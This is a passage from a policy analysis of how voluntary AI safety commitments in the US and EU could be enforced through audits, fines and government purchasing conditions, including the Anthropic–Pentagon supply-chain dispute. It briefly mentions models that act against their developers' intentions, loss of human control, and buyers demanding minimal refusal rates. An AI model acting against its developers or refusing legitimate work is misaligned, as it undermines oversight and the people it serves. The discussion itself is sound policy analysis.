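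The officials at the meeting belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted at the time that nothing gave the force a role in enforcing the accord. It has since taken on part of that role by agreeing dates with the companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the force also told the companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The force did not say what would follow such a failure.

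The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to report, until mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers, with model control and accountability as one of three subjects. The charter raises the question of whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna wants the auditors to report to a federal agency. This change would need little new text and would give someone outside the company a reason to read the audit.

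### A review framework that the public cannot read

The government can examine some models itself under a separate arrangement. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which President Biden set up as the AI Safety Institute, does the testing. Sanger describes it as a minor body beside its larger British counterpart.

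On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a broader voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The White House had shelved an earlier draft after officials and companies worried about its effect on innovation, according to the consultancy EY.

The framework applies to "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and to set a threshold above which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, decides which models cross it after consulting other officials, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

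Auditors hired under the accord depend on the developer for their fee, but the government does not, so its reviews are independent. These reviews concentrate on cyberattacks, while the accord also covers biological and chemical threats and models that act against their developers' intentions. A company can decline a review without breaking any rule or losing anything under the framework.

On 4 August, shortly after the 60-day period ended, officials went through the framework with companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. There was no plan to publish it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), and only a select group of companies would know the details, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked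 Trump to release the text and develop it openly from then on (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

There are reasonable arguments for keeping the tests secret. Foreign intelligence services would learn from a published threshold what the NSA thinks a dangerous model can do, and perhaps which American defences it considers weak. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. Companies may also be more willing to show the government an unreleased model if doing so does not expose their plans to rivals.

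These reasons do not justify keeping the rest of the framework secret. The public could learn who sees the model, what the government may do with it, and what happens after an alarming result, without learning anything about the tests. The Pentagon publishes its cybersecurity requirements for contractors, including how many points each one is worth, while keeping the information they protect private. Nobody outside the group can judge how much the AI companies agreed to. Secrecy would be harder to defend if an agency later made the framework a funding condition, because bidders would have to accept rules that the public could not check.

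### The European code of practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is much more precise than either American text and is backed by a statute. The AI Act places duties on companies that sell general-purpose AI models in Europe, and it provided for a code explaining how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office drafted the code in 2024 and 2025, consulting more than 1,000 companies, researchers, civil society groups and others. The developers could comment on drafts but had no veto. The experts published the final text on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the member states then endorsed it.

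The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

A developer that signs the safety chapter must write a framework stating in advance how much risk it will accept. It must test each model for four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control. If the risk is above the accepted level, the developer must reduce it before going ahead. It must also send the AI Office a report with its evidence by the time it releases the model. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe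 or the developer cannot find a suitable evaluator.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, and ten days for a death. The American accord calls for companies to fix problems but sets no deadline for reporting them.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A year later Meta signed the White House accord, which also calls for outside evaluation but creates no legal duty.

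A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. Signing is the simplest way to show compliance, and a company that doesn't sign has to show it by other means and can expect more questions from the Commission. A developer can avoid these duties entirely only by keeping its models off the European market.

The EU's rules miss part of the problem that led to the American accord. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a model reaches the market, so an incident inside a company's test environment may fall outside it. The American accord is vague, but it explicitly covers training.

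### What a breach costs at the end of 2026

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to a leaked filing that the Council on Foreign Relations cites, so 3 percent would have been about $138 million. That is a large fine for a missing report, but a few weeks' lead over a competitor may be worth more. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which would threaten its European sales.

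The White House accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Londono suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive consumers, could pursue a company that broke its public promises. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. A case would be easier to bring over a missed December deadline than over the original text, because it is clear whether a company has hired an auditor. But an administration that prefers self-policing would still have to decide to sue.

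California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, is firmer. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a very small sum for any of the six signatories. A company that writes its January standards into that framework could make part of the voluntary accord enforceable, which gives companies a reason to keep the two documents separate.

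The federal government could also require companies that want its contracts to adopt the accord's controls. Without such a step, a company that breaches either the accord or the review framework loses no money (L is zero), so better detection would not change its calculation. Publicity about a breach would still harm the company, and the harm may be considerable if it is about to sell shares.

### Older pledges and a planned compact

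The accord is much like a pledge that Biden obtained in July 2023 from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The list later grew to 16. The companies promised to test their models internally and externally, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content, but nobody was assigned to check and there was no penalty for breaking the promises. A year later MIT Technology Review found progress on testing, cybersecurity and watermarking, but less on public reporting of what models could do. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites those findings and notes that companies might have done some of this anyway. When Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 whether they would keep their promises, and only some said they would. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledge, told Sanger that its drafters had known it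 would not be enough, which was why Biden followed it with an executive order. Trump later revoked the order.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would each publish a framework defining the level at which risks became intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Most of the largest developers have since published a framework, some of them late. Each company sets its own limits and can change them, and no outside body decides whether a model has exceeded them. The Seoul frameworks still influenced later rules, since the EU code and California's law both require a similar document.

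Britain wants the next agreement to be between states. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The compact has no agreed text yet, so it is still undecided how precise it will be and what penalties, if any, it will include.

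### Whether the accord favours the companies that signed it

Critics have reason to worry about rules written by the largest companies. The six signatories have promised to develop standards together, and the accord raises the possibility that Congress will later turn the agreed steps into law. Smaller rivals would then have to follow rules they had no part in writing.

Audits and compliance staff also take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If an outside audit cost $5 million a year, it would take about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue but 10 percent of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs already resent the review framework because they cannot read its rulebook.

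Competition law is another concern. Amodei has asked the government to relax antitrust rules so that developers can cooperate on safety. Martin thinks Trump's signature on the accord could plausibly signal that federal enforcers would not challenge such cooperation. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down could give safety research time to catch up, but it could also spare them the expense of competing. Huijts, writing about EU law, thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful if they do not hinder newcomers, but does not extend this view to agreements that limit output or protect incumbents.

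However, the accord currently imposes costs only on the companies that signed it. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, and neither they nor any start-up has to hire an auditor or set up a board committee. The text is also loose enough that a small company could follow it cheaply. A company that trains frontier models from scratch already spends so much on computing that the cost of an audit would be unlikely to keep it out of the market. Start-ups that build products on another company's model are not the accord's main target.

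The accord in its current form probably does little to keep competitors out. The complaint about the secret review framework is better founded, because the companies involved know what the government will test for and newcomers do not. The risk of shutting out competitors would grow if Congress or a federal buyer adopted the six companies' standards without giving smaller developers a say in them.

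## Public money that reaches AI developers and the conditions on it

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). These are four of the six companies that signed the White House accord in 2026. The government therefore already has funding it could withhold from most of the accord's signatories.

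### What government business is worth to developers

The $200 million figure for each contract is a ceiling, so the Pentagon may spend much less. Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026) quotes the president of the weapons maker Anduril on the company's army agreement, which has a $20 billion ceiling: "There's no money attached to it, this is just a contract vehicle."

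Even the full $200 million is small next to what other customers pay. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*) and OpenAI's was $10 billion (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in more than $400 billion in 2025.

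| Company | Yearly revenue at the latest rate | $200 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $68 billion | 0.3% |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 0.5% |
| Alphabet (Google) | over $400 billion | under 0.05% |

These shares are too high if the Pentagon spreads its orders over several years, but they leave out the developers' other government work. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale in November gives a better measure for that company, putting all its contracts with government agencies at less than 1 percent of annual revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*.

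xAI has more to lose because it belongs to SpaceX, which launches military satellites and carries astronauts for NASA. SpaceX told investors that good relations with federal agencies were critical to its business. A threat to the launch contracts would carry far more weight than a threat to xAI's $200 million, but the government would then be punishing a rocket business for what an AI business had done.

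The condition for when compliance pays, C < p × q × L, can be applied to Anthropic. At the third-quarter rate, 1 percent of its revenue is $680 million a year. Anthropic made an operating loss in that quarter, but suppose it earns a 20 percent profit margin on government work. L, the money it would lose if the government cancelled everything, is then at most $136 million a year. If inspectors would find a breach half the time (p = 0.5) and the government would then cancel in one case in five (q = 0.2), the expected loss is $13.6 million a year.

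An expected loss of that size would justify paying $5 million a year for an outside audit, but hardly holding back a model. Anthropic's sales are about $1.3 billion a week. If delaying a release by one week cut that week's sales by 5 percent, the company would lose about $13 million in profit at the same margin. A longer delay would cost more than the government could credibly threaten to take away. A condition on purchases can probably get developers to accept audits and tests, but it gives them little reason to give up a lead over a competitor.

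Until recently the sums were smaller still. Anthropic offered Claude to federal agencies for $1 per user, and other developers made similar offers. A developer loses almost no revenue when an agency cancels a $1 subscription, though it may lose the chance to charge more later. On 27 October Anthropic announced a new deal that discounts its usage prices by 40 percent, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). It estimates that the deal could save the government $1 billion, which implies that agencies would pay about $1.5 billion. Agencies have not promised to spend anything, but L is probably growing.

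### Land, power and loans

Computing is AI developers' largest expense, and public help with it could be worth more to them than government contracts. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). If public land, loans or tax relief cut that bill by 1 percent, Anthropic would save about $9 billion over the life of the agreements.

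The US government briefly attached safety conditions to this kind of help. On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which required the Defense and Energy departments to each choose at least three federal sites to lease to companies for data centres that could train frontier models. The companies would have to pay for construction, supply new clean power, meet security requirements, and have the models they developed there evaluated for national security risks.

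President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before any company had leased a site on those terms. The replacement, Executive Order 14318, still offers federal land to large data centres and adds loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives, but it does not require anyone to evaluate the models. The earlier evaluation requirement, like the first federal rule on buying DNA, had rested only on an executive order. On 24 July the Energy Department named four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

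Other subsidies reach developers indirectly. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity. If the loan's interest rate is two percentage points below the commercial rate, Constellation saves $20 million a year. A safety condition on the loan would bind Constellation, which trains no models, and would apply to Microsoft only if Constellation included it in their contract.

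States also forgo large amounts of tax. Virginia's exemption for data-centre equipment cost it about $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. To qualify, an operator normally has to invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs. These conditions on public money are unrelated to safety.

OpenAI wants Congress to fund computing power that the government would control. In a letter to congressional leaders, its global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), compared the idea to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve and cited Los Alamos National Laboratory, which ran an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer. Developers would not receive the machines, but the government would need models to run on them. It could decide which developers' models to admit, and so would have a second market where it could set conditions.

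### How a voluntary framework becomes compulsory

Even small government purchases can have wide effects if other buyers copy the government's requirements. Tillipman writes that a statute, executive purchasing policy, or the terms of individual contracts could make a voluntary scheme, such as the White House's review of new models, compulsory for suppliers.

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act is the model for a statute. It requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use, and places no duty on companies that sell only to other buyers. Sellers who wanted federal business had to document how accessible their products were. Other large buyers then began to ask for the same document, and sellers found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to maintain two. Sellers complete the document themselves, on a template that an industry association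 developed with the government. Since 2018 the accessibility standard under Section 508 has also included privately written web guidelines, published in 2008 by the World Wide Web Consortium, a body of companies and other organisations.

Whether AI safety rules would spread in the same way depends on what they cover. A developer can keep government data on separate servers and treat everyone else's data as before. But training is so expensive that developers usually sell the same model to the government and the public, so conditions on training and testing would reach private customers more easily than conditions on data.

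A president can change purchasing rules without Congress. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only AI that follows "unbiased AI principles". The White House budget office turned the order into guidance, and agencies turned the guidance into contract terms. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 is harsher. It directs defence and intelligence agencies, where the law allows, to end contracts with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies. This includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor.

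An agency can also act alone, by giving bidders credit for participating in a code when it scores bids or by considering participation when it decides whether a bidder is reliable. This route is the hardest for outsiders to track, because the requirement may appear in only a few tenders.

Whichever route it takes, the government can set an eligibility floor or give an evaluation preference. Suppose that developer A scores 84 out of 100 and has not submitted its model for review, while developer B scores 81 and has. If review is an eligibility requirement, the agency must reject A. If review instead earns a five-point preference, B wins by 86 to 84. If A had scored 90, it would have won despite the preference, and the agency would have got the higher-scoring model.

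A floor may be hard to maintain because there are so few frontier developers. An agency that excludes one of four suppliers loses much of its choice, so officials will be tempted to grant waivers. A preference avoids this problem but has no effect once every bidder qualifies for it. Informal preferences may also matter, because most agencies lack the experts to test a model themselves and would welcome a sign that someone else had done so.

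Flow-down terms can reach a developer through a much smaller company. For example, a consulting firm might sell an agency a search tool that runs on a developer's model. If the firm's contract requires it to report incidents, the firm needs the developer to tell it about them. Even without a flow-down term, the firm has a reason to ask, since it could be liable under the False Claims Act for a false statement about the model. But a small firm has little bargaining power over Google or Anthropic, and if the developer refuses, the firm can only look for another model.

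### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, has written the most detailed purchasing terms for AI so far. Its clause on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued the clause as a "deviation" from its regulations, which let it skip formal rulemaking for now.

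Most of the clause protects government data. MeriTalk reports that contractors must keep the data apart from other customers' data, store it only in agreed or FedRAMP-authorised places, and delete it when the contract ends. They may not train models on it without permission. They have 72 hours after discovering a security incident that may affect the data to report it.

Under other terms, officials must have a way to oversee the model and intervene in what it does, and a model that works in several steps must provide a summary of the steps it records. The government can run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can stop using the model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safeguards, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

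The clause went through two drafts, and suppliers objected strongly to both. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is the March draft. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares it with the June draft, and Mondaq (2026) compares the June draft with the final text.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
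| When it applies | Any contract for AI | A language model will process government data | A language model is a material feature of the purchase, and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must use American models as much as possible | As in June, with exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |
| Political neutrality | No "ideological dogmas", with diversity policies as the example | No "ideological dogmas" | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
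| Other companies | Contractor answers for all of its AI providers | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |

The June version would have reached developers, operators and integrators that had no contract with the government, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026). Nvidia objected that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA adopted much the same principle. PSC (2026), a contractors' trade association, had called the flow-down terms unworkable for developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. When anyone can download a model, its developer does not know who is using it. Under the final clause, a developer in that position has no flow-down duties unless it handles government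 data itself.

The clause still overrides companies' own commercial terms, and GSA did not withdraw the proposal as Palantir had asked. According to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries about the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" because nobody has defined the term. Companies heavily influenced the text, but GSA can rewrite or withdraw it without their consent, so it falls short of a joint safety code.

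The clause also does little for public safety outside government. Suppose a developer releases a new model that gives better instructions for making a pathogen than the old one did. If the change weakened the model's safeguards, the contractor has to notify the agency within seven days. The agency can stop using the model, but the developer may keep selling it to everyone else. The clause does not require an outside audit, pre-release tests for dangerous abilities, or reports of incidents that do not affect government data.

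### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Two terms in the March draft would have weakened developers' own safety rules. One gave the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose", and the other barred the system from refusing a request because of the seller's "discretionary policies". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) points out that GSA published the draft days after a public fight over the same question. In June, GSA limited the licence to each contract's purposes and the model's commercially available features, which presumably include its refusals.

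The dispute began when the Pentagon sought to use Claude for all lawful purposes and Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

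Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label bars a company's products from military contracts and can require other contractors to remove them from their military work. He announced the decision four days before signing the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because he relied on two statutes.

A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the ban and the designation under the first statute. In August the court ruled that this designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

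The appeals court was interpreting the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that manipulation need not be malicious. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation under its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the law required bad intent.

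The Pentagon had good reason to worry that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and many people would rather have an elected government than a company decide which lawful operations go ahead. But the Pentagon could have addressed that concern by buying from another company. The designation went further by also restricting what other contractors could use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court gave weight to Anthropic's ability to train and update its model, an ability every AI developer has.

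On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company can promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

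Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). That is far more than the $200 million contract, presumably because other customers also became wary, though no court has tested the figure. The company could evidently bear the loss. Growth rates in The Straits Times' report imply that its third-quarter revenue was about three and a half times its first-quarter revenue, and it raised $81.3 billion in a November share sale. Anthropic kept its two limits, and civilian agencies continued to buy Claude.

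Smaller developers, or those more dependent on public contracts, may not be able to hold out in the same way. Biddle reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that the Pentagon has also asked OpenAI for a system with "minimal refusal rates". Reducing mistaken refusals that hinder legitimate work is reasonable, but a buyer that rewards fewer refusals may also get fewer justified ones.

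In this dispute, the chance that the government would act (q) was close to one. Hospitals and sports bodies usually get months or years to correct a fault, but the president acted within a day. He was responding to a disagreement over contract terms, and nobody had accused Anthropic of breaking a safety rule. A government that uses its purchasing power this readily could enforce a safety code effectively, but it could also force a developer to drop one.

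The government also has stronger tools than purchasing. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, citing a security concern that it did not disclose. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions after 18 days, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. Such an order threatens a developer's worldwide sales, while a cancelled contract threatens less than 1 percent of Anthropic's sales. Five senators wrote to the administration, accepting that its security concerns may have been real but objecting that companies could not know the standard or how to appeal.

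### How far a condition may reach

The main constitutional limit on these conditions comes from *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*, a 2013 Supreme Court ruling on HIV/AIDS funding. Congress had barred groups from spending the money on promoting prostitution and required them to adopt a policy opposing it. The groups challenged only the policy requirement, fearing that it would alienate the people they were trying to help and restrict what they could say in work they paid for themselves.

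The groups won by six votes to two. To separate limits on a funded programme from limits on a recipient's other speech, Chief Justice Roberts drew on two earlier cases. In 1991 the Court had let the government bar family planning clinics from giving abortion advice within a federally funded project, because the clinics could still give it outside the project. In 1984 it had struck down a ban on editorials by public broadcasters that took federal grants, because a station that got only 1 percent of its income from those grants could not broadcast editorials even with its own money. Anthropic gets about as small a share of its income from government contracts.

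The ruling protects speech, so it would probably allow many safety conditions that cover a whole company. Requiring government suppliers to let outsiders test all their frontier models would regulate conduct, much as the NIH Guidelines do when they cover privately funded experiments at any institution that takes NIH money. Requiring a company to endorse the government's view of AI risk would be much more like the policy on prostitution.

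Political neutrality is a harder case. An agency can presumably specify what kind of answers it wants from a model it buys. But in its clause, GSA asks contractors to "design, train, and configure" models for objectivity, and training also affects the answers that private customers get. A developer might avoid this effect by giving the government's version separate instructions. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as its developer's speech.

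A president also needs authority from Congress to set conditions on federal purchases. The main purchasing statute lets the president set policies for economical and efficient buying. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that this probably did not allow President Biden to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. A president who required suppliers to audit every model they sell would face a similar challenge but have a stronger defense, because the government often buys the same models as other customers.

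A condition can also be unlawful because of the amount of money at stake, but that rule protects only states. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's Medicaid funding, which was over 10 percent of an average state's budget, if the state refused to expand the programme. A company can decline the government's business more easily than a state can leave Medicaid, and a developer that earns less than 1 percent of its revenue from the government would have trouble arguing that it had no choice.

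## What the cases have in common and where they differ

American hospitals as a group get more than two-fifths of their income from Medicare and Medicaid, while Anthropic gets less than 1 percent of its revenue from government contracts. Most organisations in the other sectors fall between the two. The sectors also differ in who writes the rules and who checks them.

| Sector | Who wrote the code | Money that depends on it | Weight in the recipient's income | Who checks | Sanctions used | Measured result |
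|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | WADA; governments and sports bodies can each block amendments | Grants to sports bodies and anti-doping agencies | Large for many Olympic sports, small for rich leagues | WADA, by questionnaire and audit | Exclusion from events, loss of flag, fines | Signatories' rules match; about 0.8% of samples test positive; trend in doping unknown |
| Hospitals (US) | Federal agency, plus private accreditors and the fire safety body | Medicare and Medicaid payments | Over two-fifths on average | Accreditors that hospitals pay, or state inspectors | Deadlines; very rarely an end to payment | Accreditors missed serious faults in 42% of re-inspected hospitals (2019) |
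| Laboratories and DNA orders | NIH with scientists; government and DNA companies in parallel texts | Research grants; sales to grant-funded laboratories | Large for many university laboratories; perhaps 23–30% of world DNA sales | Institutions' own committees; government testing of DNA suppliers planned | Loss of some grants for one researcher | 36 of 38 companies filled test orders, before the DNA condition began |
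| Private security | Companies, governments and civil society, each with a veto | Contracts to guard diplomats and other officials | Large for some contractors; about 1% of the world market | Auditors that companies pay, then ICoCA | No expulsions in the year to October 2025 | 177 member companies; no count of injuries |
| Defence cybersecurity (US) | Government, after public comment | Defence contracts | From nearly all to very little | Mostly the companies themselves | 17 fraud settlements, the largest $13 million | About three-quarters of 220 inspected contractors fell short |

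The amount of funding at stake is a poor predictor of the result. Hospitals have more to lose than almost anyone, yet inspectors kept finding serious faults in them. The effect of the money is also hard to separate from that of publicity and new laws, which often came at the same time. Two codes from other sectors help separate these effects, because one ran for years with no outside sanction and the other gained a funding condition and later lost it.

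### A chemical industry code without an outside sanction

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The association therefore made the code a condition of membership.

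The code contained over 100 management practices but set no emissions targets. A company could meet the duty to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each year the company's chief executive signed a self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. The association had expelled nobody for breaking the code when King and Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

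The study used a federal register of toxic emissions covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit that year. Plants that emitted more than this were counted as dirtier. The study then compared how fast members and non-members improved.

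Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program were dirtier than their peers to begin with, and from 1990 they improved no faster than non-members, or more slowly in some models. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the industry association could have pointed to real progress among its members even if the code caused none of it. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have done more for companies outside it, by drawing public attention to them.

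The evidence that members did worse is weak, because members may have reported their emissions more carefully and the gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between firms. The finding that membership had no visible benefit is better supported.

A company that joins because it has a stubborn pollution problem will improve slowly whatever the code does, which can make the code look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by predicting membership from facts that should not affect the plant under study. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical, where local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join but would not directly clean up a plant in Louisiana. The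 method assumes that Dow does not carry cleaner techniques from one plant to the other. The researchers tested this assumption, but it may not hold for every large firm.

A study of 3,278 plants, with data up to 2001, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar non-member plants. Pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year across all the plants, so the increase offset roughly four years of decline. The study's working paper, which used a smaller sample, had found no average effect on pollution per employee, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

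The same researchers got the opposite result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69.3 percent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, also found a reduction, but of only 0.66 per 100, or about 15 percent if the starting rate was the same. Members probably followed the safety advice without a penalty because an explosion damages a company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people.

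The association redesigned the programme in 2002. According to Quality Digest, companies then had to obtain third-party certification and report their performance for publication. Certification became mandatory in 2005, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions in 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents in 1,136 plants over the same years.

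One explanation is that no funder or regulator was prepared to act on a failed audit. Another is that auditors checked management systems, which a company can keep in good order without cutting its emissions. The studies can't separate the two, and the second applies equally to private security companies' certificates.

The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that members have cut the intensity of their sulphur oxide emissions by 39 percent since 2017. King and Lenox found this kind of progress among both members and non-members, so judging whether membership contributed to the cut would require the same figure for non-members.

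King and Lenox contrast the chemical code with the American nuclear industry's, whose safety institute was backed by a regulator. The institute had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King concludes that effective programmes combine impartial checks with outside pressure. That pressure doesn't have to be financial and can, for example, be the threat of regulation.

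### A gender-equality charter that gained and lost a funding condition

Athena SWAN is a British charter on gender equality in universities, not a safety code. It is useful here only because its funding condition has known start and end dates, nine years apart. Universities launched the charter in 2005. Departments apply for bronze, silver or gold awards by analysing their own staff figures and writing an action plan, which a panel assesses.

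In July 2011 Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer, announced that the National Institute for Health Research did not expect to shortlist medical schools without an Athena SWAN silver award for its next round of biomedical research centres. In that round, in 2016, 20 partnerships of hospitals and universities received £816 million over five years, an average of about £41 million each.

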